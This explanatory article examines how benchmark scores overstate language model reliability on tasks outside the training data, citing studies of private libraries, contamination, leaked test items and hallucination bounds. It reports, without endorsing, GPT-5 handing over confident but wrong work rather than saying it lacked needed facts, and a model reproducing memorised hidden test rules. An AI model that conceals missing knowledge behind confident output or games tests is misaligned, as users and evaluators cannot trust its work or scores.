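# Language model benchmark scores and reliability on tasks outside the training data

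## What it means for a task to lie outside the training data

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a huge collection of existing text well. That collection is the training data, and it covers some subjects thousands of times and others not at all. For example, many Python programmers check data with Pydantic, a free library (a package of ready-made code). Its second version changed many of its commands, and the web has many guides, forum answers and finished programs that show how to make the switch. The training data contains the answer to a question about that switch many times over, but it doesn't contain the answer to the same question about a library that one company wrote for its own staff.

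Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) made nearly this comparison in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*. They had models from seven families write the Pydantic update without files, tools or documentation, and scored the code with 79 automatic tests. In 32 of 36 attempts, the models passed the same 53 tests. The researchers then replaced every Pydantic name with an invented one but left the library's behaviour unchanged. In 66 of 70 attempts, the models passed only the same 24 tests, regardless of model. Those 24 tests covered ordinary application code, while the tests the models failed depended on the renamed rules.

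A model's stored knowledge is what it can produce from its weights alone. Supplied knowledge is what it receives at the time of use, such as text in the prompt, search results and files it can open. To measure the two separately, Mohammadi and colleagues invented four software libraries, each with an update that had to meet 12 requirements. Using only stored knowledge, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 attempts. With the change log and the old source code in the prompt, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 requirements, and 213 met all 12. The researchers concede that their scoring, which looked for set markers in the code, can reward copying from the prompt. Even so, the rise from zero to nearly full marks means that the models could do this kind of programming and lacked only the facts.

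A task lies outside the training data when the knowledge it needs was absent from training, was very rare there, or has changed since. If training covered a task's subject matter and form well, the task is in-distribution. Most benchmarks, the standard question sets that researchers use to score and compare models, consist largely of such tasks.

### Four kinds of outside knowledge

Some tasks lie outside the training data because they were never public. Companies keep much of their code and most of their specifications private. In *When Language Model Meets Private Library*, Zan, Chen and colleagues (2022) imitated this by turning pandas, a popular Python library for tables, into a fake private library called Monkey, in which a "dataframe" became a "knowledgeframe". Codex 12B, an early OpenAI code model, solved 18.88% of 101 problems at the first attempt with pandas, but only 1.47% with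 Monkey. *EVOR* (2024) reported that a later model, CodeLlama, solved 80.2% of the Monkey problems without documentation. The problems had been on the code-sharing site GitHub since 2022, and the *EVOR* researchers suspected that CodeLlama had trained on them. A task is therefore outside the training data only relative to a particular model, and later models may train on it.

A town's by-law can be public on an open website and still appear only once, or never, in training data containing trillions of words. AI companies gather web text with crawlers, programs that follow links from page to page, and do not disclose how their crawlers choose pages. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) draws on research showing that crawlers' choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The by-law lacks most of these traits, so crawlers may be less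 likely to collect it.

A task can lie outside the training data because it depends on something, such as a tax rate or a library command, that changed after the model's training cutoff, the last date its training data covers. The model's stored answer was once correct, which makes the error hard to spot. *NovelAPIBench* (2026) tests models on functions that 20 software libraries recently added or altered. It uses the same release-date boundary for all six models, so each model's set of 1,569 to 1,740 tasks can include functions that came out before that model's cutoff but still proved hard for it. In 16% to 19% of each model's tasks, the function was an old one whose inputs had changed.

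A task can lie outside the training data because it contradicts what the model learned. For example, a firm may have a house rule that conflicts with a practice that is correct everywhere else. The model may then give the wrong answer because it learned the usual one so strongly, even when the prompt contains the right one. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed a few symbols in a familiar library and checked which names the models used. The models handled 30% of the renamed symbols correctly when five were renamed and 18% when ten were. The share of cases that mixed old and new names in the same work rose from 8% to 35%.

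In another of their experiments, by contrast, a written coding standard conflicted with the code already in a project, and the models followed the standard in all 39 trials. They did so even where it required clearly worse practice, such as storing money in a number format that introduces rounding errors. Models seem to depart from habit more readily when given an explicit rule than when given a list of changed names, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

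These kinds overlap. A hospital's dosing rule belongs to three of them if it is unpublished, was revised last month and contradicts the textbook. It helps to know which kinds apply because the remedies differ. A search engine may find the by-law, but it will never find the hospital's unpublished rule. When a rule contradicts the textbook, someone also has to check that the model followed it.

### Unfamiliar skills and unfamiliar wording

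A model can have every fact it needs and still fail because the task requires a kind of reasoning it does badly. The simplest way to distinguish this from missing knowledge is to supply the facts. If the model still fails, missing facts were not the whole problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, tested models on two recent Python libraries and gave them the full specification of every function each problem required. On one of the two problem sets, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 29.95% to 39.04%, and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models rose from 35.88% to 44.22%. In one failure, a small model didn't convert an input to the library's own array format, even though its prompt included that requirement.

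Those models are old, and Mohammadi and colleagues saw near-complete recovery with newer ones, which suggests that the weakness has shrunk, though they used different tasks. Without documentation, models with no knowledge of a library still solved up to a third of the problems, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of these solutions used ordinary code instead of the library. Including a private library in the question does not put a task outside the training data if familiar code can solve it.

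Changes in wording alone can also lower scores. *When Names Disappear* (2025) had models predict a program's output, then changed the names inside the program and asked again. The prompt contained the whole program both times and the logic was identical, so no fact was missing. With misleading names, GPT-4o still dropped from 76.6% to 71.1% and Qwen3-Coder from 92.6% to 83.7%, and in several other settings the drops exceeded 20%. The renaming in the Monkey and Pydantic experiments took away knowledge but also made the text look strange, so the strangeness probably caused part of the drop in each.

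### Why outsiders can seldom check

Checking whether a task was outside a model's training data requires access to that data, which only the developer has for most leading models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was just over 40 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. No company, including IBM, which scored 95, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results for.

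New laws have changed this less than one might expect. Since January 2026 California has required a "high-level summary" of training data, and the European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" one, with enforcement since August 2026. Developers have responded to both with broad categories. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at trillions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Europe, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single account of data types and quantities for that model and all its later releases. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin evaluated 80 of the European summaries, and AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the summaries are often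 vague, incomplete and hard to access. Even a perfect summary would not show whether a particular manual was in the data. Developers also have reasons to disclose little. Orr points to copyright lawsuits and to xAI's challenge to the California law in court, partly on trade-secret grounds.

Even a model's cutoff date may be undocumented. *NovelAPIBench* separately tested only the functions newer than each model's cutoff, but had to use the release date for the five of six models whose cutoff was undocumented. The release date is a safe substitute, since a model cannot have trained on something that appeared after its release. Outsiders can therefore be fairly sure that a task lies outside the training data only when it involves later events or newly invented material. Rarity is the hardest to establish, because that would require counting how often a fact appears in data that outsiders cannot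 search.

### How a benchmark can hide the gap

Suppose that a model succeeds on a share a_in of in-distribution tasks and a share a_out of tasks outside the training data. If a fraction w of the tasks in some collection are outside, the overall success rate S is a weighted average:

S = (1 − w) · a_in + w · a_out

Suppose a model's accuracy is 92% on tasks inside its training data (a_in) and 30% on tasks outside it (a_out), a gap of 62 points. On a benchmark in which 5% of the questions are outside, the model scores 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 30 = 88.9%. On a job in which half the tasks are outside, it scores 0.5 × 92 + 0.5 × 30 = 61%. Both figures are correct for the same model, and they differ because the share of outside tasks differs.

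The figures are illustrative, though 30% is about the models' pass rate on the renamed Pydantic update (24 of 79 tests). The table holds a_in at 92% and varies a_out.

| Success outside the training data (a_out) | Benchmark with w = 0 | Benchmark with w = 5% | Job with w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92% | 87.4% | 46% |
| 30% | 92% | 88.9% | 61% |
| 60% | 92% | 90.4% | 76% |
| 100% | 92% | 92.4% | 96% |

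With no outside questions, the benchmark score is 92% in every row. The benchmark doesn't measure a_out, so success on the job could be anywhere from 46% to 96%. Adding a few outside questions barely helps. Doubling a_out from 30% to 60% raises the second benchmark score by 1.5 points, which is close to the sampling error of about 1.4 points on a 500-question test. A buyer comparing two models on such a test could easily miss a 15-point difference in success on the job.

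Adding more questions of the same sort to a benchmark does not show how reliable a model is on other kinds of task. In its *New Report* of February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the expected score over the wider population of similar questions. Statistical methods can estimate the second from the first and calculate error bars, but the estimate applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. If the benchmark has no questions about unpublished specifications, the error bars do not cover them. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state the underlying assumption that a test result carries over to use when training, test and use all draw on one distribution of data. They also argue that general AI is impossible, but the statistical point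 here neither needs nor supports that much larger claim.

The formula simplifies by using a single a_out. A model may do well on rare facts and badly on rules that contradict its training, so the true value depends on which kinds of task a job contains. It also depends on what the user supplies. In the invented-library experiment, the models went from solving none of the tasks to solving almost all of them when the prompt included a change log, although w was unchanged.

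### Accuracy and reliability

All of these figures are averages, which leave out much that a user cares about. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering to separate accuracy from reliability. It defines reliability to include consistency (getting the same result when a task is repeated), robustness (to changes such as rephrased instructions or a faulty tool) and predictability (stated confidence that matches actual success). It also includes safety, the severity of the damage when something goes wrong, but scores it separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

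One way to measure consistency is to run each task several times, take the share p of runs that succeed, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Two models that are both 80% accurate can score very differently on this measure. A model that always solves the same 80 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 20 scores 1. A model that solves every task four times out of five scores 0.36, and its chance of getting any one task right five times in a row is about a third. Real results also differ in this way. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. Results for each question varied less from run to run on the set about simple tables than on the set about logical validity.

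Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks with five runs per task. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration, the match between average confidence and average success, improved noticeably. On one benchmark, however, recent models were no better than older ones at giving lower confidence to the answers they got wrong, and a few were worse. These results come from only two benchmarks, and the researchers did not sort tasks by whether training covered them.

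For tasks outside the training data, whether the model flags them may matter more than its average success rate. In the earlier example of a job with a 61% success rate, 39 of every 100 tasks fail, and 35 of those failures are among the 50 outside tasks. If the model flagged every outside task, a person could take over those 50, and only 4 errors would remain among the other 50. If it flagged none, all 39 errors would be left unmarked in the finished work.

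Models differ widely in whether they report that they lack the information a task requires. Mohammadi and colleagues withheld every fact that a coding task needed and recorded whether the model reported that it was blocked. Claude Opus did so in 8 of 8 trials, Claude Sonnet in 2 of 8, and GPT-5 in 0 of 8. GPT-5 delivered confident but wrong work each time.

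## Test questions that resemble or repeat the training data

Most benchmark questions cover subjects that are common in the training data, which in some cases contains the questions themselves. This can happen by accident, because benchmarks are public and other websites copy and discuss them. The score then partly measures how much of the test was in the training data.

An exact duplicate is a training text that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate poses the same underlying problem in different words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) gives an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises. The exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning a list that contains other lists into one plain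 list. MBPP's own solution keeps a stack of unfinished lists and works through them in a loop. The researchers found a training text in which a function does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs share little wording and use different methods, but a model that has learned one should be able to solve the exercise.

A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training on practice examples of the same type, matching the expected answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) call this "benchmaxxing" and use "benchleaking" only when the test questions themselves enter the training data. The boundary is blurry because a practice example close enough to a test question is a semantic duplicate of it.

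### Searching a model's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could look for duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish that data. They converted texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The training texts they converted were a random 1% of the pretraining data, the general text that a model learns from first, and all the data from the later stages of training. They then measured how close each benchmark question was to each of these training texts.

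Texts with close embeddings often share only a topic. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, check for semantic duplicates. For each MBPP exercise and each problem from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, it checked candidates taken from the closest 0.1% of texts. A stronger model rechecked the matches. On 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly classed at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates. It missed 30% of the CodeForces duplicates in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem.

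Every MBPP exercise and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate. The true CodeForces share is probably higher, because the researchers searched only a small part of the pretraining data. These figures don't mean that anyone cheated. Flattening a list is a standard programming exercise, and the judge could count a CodeForces problem as duplicated if a training text supplied the main idea for a large part of the solution. A student who has worked through a good textbook has also seen duplicates, in this sense, of many exam questions.

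The study also searched for duplicates of its other two benchmarks. It found none of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that the model must solve from clues. But it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, in the data for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour the approaches that succeed. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage. The developers have since corrected the error.

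Developers try to filter out test questions, usually by searching for long stretches of shared text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4, for example, looked for matching strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the duplicates they had found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. Such filters can catch a copied exercise but not a rewritten one that shares no long stretch of text with the original.

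### Training on half of a benchmark

To test how much duplicates matter, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 (trained the finished model a little further) on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. A model that only memorised answers would improve only on the half whose duplicates it had seen. They also tested the model on a control benchmark from a related field, to see whether any improvement extended beyond the original benchmark.

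The table gives accuracy on the unseen half. The ranges cover several ways of producing semantic duplicates.

| Benchmark | Before | After exact duplicates | After semantic duplicates | Control, before and after semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.3% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective: 28.3%, then 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 43.4% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, then 49.3–50.7% |
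| MBPP | 46.4% | 48.8% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, then 67.0% |

On MuSR, the unseen half improved by at least 20 points, as much as the seen half. The researchers call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to new questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. ZebraLogic fits this pattern less well, because semantic duplicates did not improve its score and the most heavily altered ones lowered it by more than 8 points. Fine-tuning on texts that were similar to the questions but not duplicates barely changed the MuSR and MBPP scores and cut the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%, so a shared topic does not explain the gains.

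The claim that the gains are shallow depends on the controls, which the researchers admit are imperfect. TrueDetective is so hard that Olmo 3 scores 28%, barely above the 24% it would get by guessing, so a real but modest improvement in reasoning might not show up there. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which practice at logic puzzles would hardly help with. HumanEval, another set of short Python problems, is the best match of the three, and there the score rose by almost 12 points. The experiment is good evidence that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest of it, but much weaker evidence that the gain doesn't extend to other benchmarks. Some of the MuSR gain may also come from imitating Claude's worked solutions, since a better teacher model produced larger gains.

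In those runs, Olmo 3 trained only on duplicates. To test a more realistic proportion, the researchers used their finding that 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts to an MBPP exercise were semantic duplicates. That is 0.04% of all texts, or 4 duplicates of any one question per 10,000 training examples. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through this data, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher on the unseen mysteries than a copy trained without duplicates. For two Qwen models, the differences were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

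It is debatable whether this level of contamination was realistic. The rate came from MBPP, whereas the search of Olmo 3's data had found no MuSR duplicates, and a mix in which 5% of the examples are murder mysteries is unusual. Olmo 3 also showed no effect after five passes, and part of the later difference arose because the copy trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. The difference of 10 to 11 points shows how much effect a small amount of contamination can have, but it can't be subtracted from a published score as a correction.

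A different method gives some support to the idea of shallow generalization. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, measured the probability a model assigns to the text of a test question, first alone and then after another question from the same benchmark. The extra question usually raises this probability if the benchmark is unfamiliar, but tends to lower it if the model trained on the benchmark, because it disrupts what the model memorised. The contamination score is the share of questions on which the probability falls, and it separated known training data from unseen data almost perfectly across 13 models. After fine-tuning on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a model got a high contamination score even on MMLU questions it had not trained on, but the score rose only modestly on other question-and-answer benchmarks.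 The score doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so it cannot show how much accuracy would have changed.

Zawalski and colleagues also checked more than 40 recent models for contamination on widely used benchmarks. Most scored well below the range that indicates heavy contamination, and the largest models generally had very low contamination scores.

An older check, which compares a model's scores on a benchmark and on a fresh replica of it, can expose memorised questions but not shallow generalization from practice at the question type. In 2024, for example, researchers wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular test of school arithmetic. A model that does worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K has probably memorised some of GSM8K. The MuSR experiment shows how a contaminated model could pass this check. After training on exact duplicates, Olmo 3 scored 87.9% on the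 seen half and 87.3% on the unseen half. The two scores are almost equal, although training on the benchmark had added more than 20 points.

### Models that recite the test

Outsiders cannot search the training data of most models, so Qin and colleagues looked for test questions in what the models write. They tested base models, which have finished pretraining but have not yet learned to follow instructions, so they continue whatever text they receive. Testers usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it after the answer, but Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, solved a HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with the official solutions and a misspelling from the original, "examble", although none of this was in the prompt.

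The researchers applied this continuation test to four base models on 20 benchmarks. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced, word for word, the whole question, any answer options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's ordinary benchmark scores with every leaked item marked wrong. The table shows the averages over all 20 benchmarks and the results for four of them, including OpenBookQA (elementary science) and GPQA-Main (graduate-level science).

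| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval items leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| GSM8K items leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| OpenBookQA items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GPQA-Main items leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

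A complete match is strong evidence that a model trained on the question, because it is hard to see how it could otherwise produce a misspelt problem and its official solution. WinoGrande is an exception because its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model given one can write the other without having trained on it. All four models "leaked" 13% to 14% of the benchmark. A result of zero does little to prove that the questions were absent from the training data, since the test finds only what a model reproduces. The test also cannot detect training examples that have the same meaning as a question but different wording.

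ERNIE drops from first place to last when leaked items count as wrong, but this does not show that it is the weakest of the four models, because the adjustment assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it had never seen it. With 80.1% of GSM8K leaked, no model could get an adjusted score above 19.9%. ERNIE's was 17.21%, so it solved about 86% of the questions for which the researchers had found no leak, compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. Leakage therefore seems to have raised its GSM8K score fairly little.

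The same calculation gives a different result for GPQA-Main, where ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and about 50% of the rest. The other three models scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the full test, so ERNIE's lead on this benchmark may come entirely from the leak. ERNIE could also have done better on the leaked questions because they happened to be easier.

ERNIE would therefore score at least 68.55, the adjusted average, on a clean version of the same tests, provided the researchers found every leaked item. If they missed some, the minimum is lower. When they counted an item as leaked even if the model had reproduced only the question, ERNIE's average fell to 60.93. Neither number is an estimate of ERNIE's score without contamination.

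The study also tested four models at only one time, so it cannot support the claim in its title that leakage is accelerating. Two of the four lost less than 2 points, so a base model can average close to 80 on these tests with very little detectable leakage. Baidu offers the ERNIE model as a starting point for other developers to train further (*ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base*, 2026). A developer who builds on it starts with a contaminated model, however carefully they filter their own data.

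Weaker tests can flag many questions without giving strong evidence that a model saw them in training. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, asked six older models to restore a hidden word in each of 513 MMLU questions and, in a second exercise, a hidden wrong answer option. They flagged a question if the model restored the word or at least half of the option, and on average this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They compared the hidden-word results with the chance of picking the right word at random from the whole vocabulary, which is too low a baseline because both people and language models can often fill in a missing word in a sentence they have never read. Restoring a wrong option word for word, which the models did 14.2% of the time, is harder to explain without earlier exposure to the question.

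### Hidden tests and altered tasks

Leaks can also involve the tests used to grade a task, which the model is never supposed to see. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that a model carries out on a computer, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. Hidden tests check that each voice stays within a certain range, but the instructions don't mention ranges. When Qin and colleagues had Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recent Chinese model, list its instructions, it gave all four ranges. Harmony textbooks also print standard vocal ranges, so this is weaker evidence of a leak than a copied misspelling. A comparison with the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, is more telling. According to an automatic judge, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks while solving them normally, compared with 1 of 63 for Kimi K3.

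Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported this behaviour, edited a task so that it contradicted one of the hidden rules. The model kept applying the old rule, whereas the models in Mohammadi and colleagues' coding-standard experiment followed the written rule rather than the conventions in the existing code. A rule memorised from a test may be harder to override than a convention the model picks up from the files it is given.

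MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo released in October 2026, applies the same idea to a whole benchmark. It takes 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long programming jobs, and changes their requirements or starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase file names, then updates the reference solutions and tests to match. DeepSWE was already an attempt to avoid contamination, which OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives as one reason for abandoning that older coding benchmark. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's tasks are written from scratch and never added to the public projects they concern.

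Qin and colleagues ran two models on both versions of the 89 tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. They take this as a sign that the models may be overfitted (too closely adapted) to the original tasks.

The altered tasks may also be harder, because an extra requirement is one more thing to get wrong, even for a model that has seen neither version. Added difficulty could also produce similar losses in the two models, which dropped 13.3 and 15.8 points. Testing a model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out could help separate the two explanations. Its drop from the original tasks to the altered ones would measure the added difficulty, and only a larger drop in another model would suggest familiarity with the originals. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 13 to 16 points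 comes from difficulty and how much from familiarity.

MaxxBench gives the model the changed requirement, so no facts are missing. The difficulty is following an instruction that departs from a familiar task. Even a drop in score caused purely by familiarity would therefore not show how a model copes without the knowledge it needs.

### What removing leaked questions leaves out

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, 25 of which need knowledge from outside the training data, and its developers delete 200 leaked ones. The share of outside questions rises from 5% to 8.3%, but there are still only 25. If a model's true success rate on such questions is 30%, the standard error on 25 questions is about 9 percentage points, so the benchmark gives only a rough estimate of that rate before or after the deletion. If the original benchmark had no outside questions, deleting leaked ones only makes its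 score a more accurate measure of performance on in-distribution tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to this concern. Developers may not need models that generalize widely if they can add every common task to the training data. This is a reasonable plan for common tasks. A model trained on thousands of murder mysteries may really be better at them, which helps users with that kind of work even if the improvement is shallow. The plan fails for a specification that its owner has never published, because the developer cannot train on it.

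Writing new questions does not solve the problem either, because a question with no duplicate anywhere can still be about something the model knows thoroughly. DeepSWE's tasks are new, but they concern 91 active open-source projects whose code models may well have trained on. Similarly, a benchmark of 500 original questions about Pydantic, all kept secret, would be free of duplicates but would not test the model on private libraries.

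## Rare facts and whether models admit not knowing them

Training data may contain thousands of explanations of a Pydantic command and no mention of a private library. Between these extremes, many facts appear in only one or a few documents. A model may be unable to produce such a fact even after training on it. Each document changes the model's weights only slightly, so a birthday printed in one obituary affects them much less than Einstein's, which appears in many documents.

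In some subjects, a model can use a general pattern to work out facts that its training data doesn't repeat. A model that has learned the rules of arithmetic can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 even if no document compares the two numbers. But it can't work out a stranger's birthday or the default setting of an obscure program from a rule. If the model hasn't learned such a fact, it can only guess or abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it doesn't know.

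### How accuracy rises with frequency

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured the effect of a fact's rarity on models whose training data was public. They ran software over 2.1 terabytes of text to record which people, places and things each document named. Then, for each question in two factual question sets, they counted the documents that named both the subject and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence.

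BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The document counts are rough, because only 33% of a sample of 300 matched documents that the researchers read contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

Two checks suggest that questions about rare facts are not simply harder than others. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching training documents. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had done badly on them too.

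Most questions in TriviaQA, one of the two sets, are about facts with 100 to 100,000 matching documents, so the average score on such a test mostly reflects performance on well-covered facts.

Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, but accuracy rose slowly with size. Extending the trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10^18) weights to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents. The estimate came from a single family of models trained on the same data. Accuracy on obscure facts has since risen a lot without anyone building a model near that size, so adding weights was evidently not the only way to improve it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) review the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and conclude that larger models have raised average performance but still fail on rare and specialised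 knowledge.

### Facts that appear only once

Some errors would remain even if a model memorised its training data perfectly. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, meaning those that can't be worked out from a rule or pattern. They derived a lower limit on hallucination, which means making confident statements that are false or unsupported. Their proof uses the Good-Turing estimate, which puts the chance that the next item drawn will be new at the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once.

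Suppose the training data contains 100 statements of people's birthdays. Ten famous people account for eight statements each, and twenty other people for one each. The once-seen share is the share of statements about people who appear only once, which here is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The Good-Turing estimate is that about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources would be about someone other than these thirty people.

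A model that has only been pretrained imitates its sources, so it also gives birthdays for unfamiliar people about 20% of the time. Nearly all of these are wrong, because there are 365 possible dates and no pattern to predict the right one. Memorising the twenty birthdays that appear once in the data does not prevent these errors, because they concern people the data never covered. The once-seen birthdays are used only to estimate how many such people there are.

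Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the once-seen share, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces the answers to which it gives a probability above 1/E, taken together, and how often those answers occur in real text. δ is usually small after pretraining, because a simple rescaling could still improve the predictions of a model with a large δ.

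With s = 20%, a billion training examples and δ = 0, the second and third terms come to about half a percentage point each, so at least 19% of the model's answers must be wrong. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the guaranteed minimum error rate drops to 7.7%. The minimum drops because the proof can guarantee less with less data, not because less data leads to fewer errors.

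The theorem assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that the right answer to one question gives no clue to any other. It also assumes that users ask about the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data. These assumptions don't hold in practice, and Kalai and colleagues expect that to add errors in most cases. The last assumption fails completely for a question about an unpublished specification. None of the relevant facts were in the training data, so counting the facts that appeared there once can't predict how often the model will be wrong.

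Kalai and Vempala suggest that many facts appear only once even in a collection as large as the web, for example in the minutes of public meetings. In collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, the share that appears only once often stays about the same as the collection grows, so adding text may not shrink it.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program's δ is large, since it is not designed to match how often real text gives an answer. Post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can push a model in the same direction.

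The bound also doesn't apply to facts that a model can look up, because the proof assumes the model has only its training examples. In practice, searching reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports a test of realistic conversations in which Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

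A further limit is that Kalai and Vempala's framework defines a fact as a statement that the sources could contain, as *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacked.

The bound also explains only part of what Kandpal and colleagues measured. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear several times, but BLOOM failed on about three-quarters of the questions with around ten matching documents. Even allowing for documents that matched by accident, much of that failure must have another cause. Kalai and Vempala mention limited capacity, since the same weights also store many other kinds of information.

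### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Tuning a model to score well on ordinary benchmarks encourages it to guess rather than abstain, even if it is able to abstain. Most of these benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores none. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, MuSR and the coding test SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

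They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

If a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40, guessing on those 40 will add an average of 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones.

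| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses on the 40 | Score if it abstains on the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point | 40 | 60 |
| 9 points | −200 | 60 |

Under ordinary grading, the model that guesses scores 10 points higher, although it would give a user 30 wrong answers with no sign of which ones they are. If each wrong answer loses 1 point, the model that abstains leads by 20 points.

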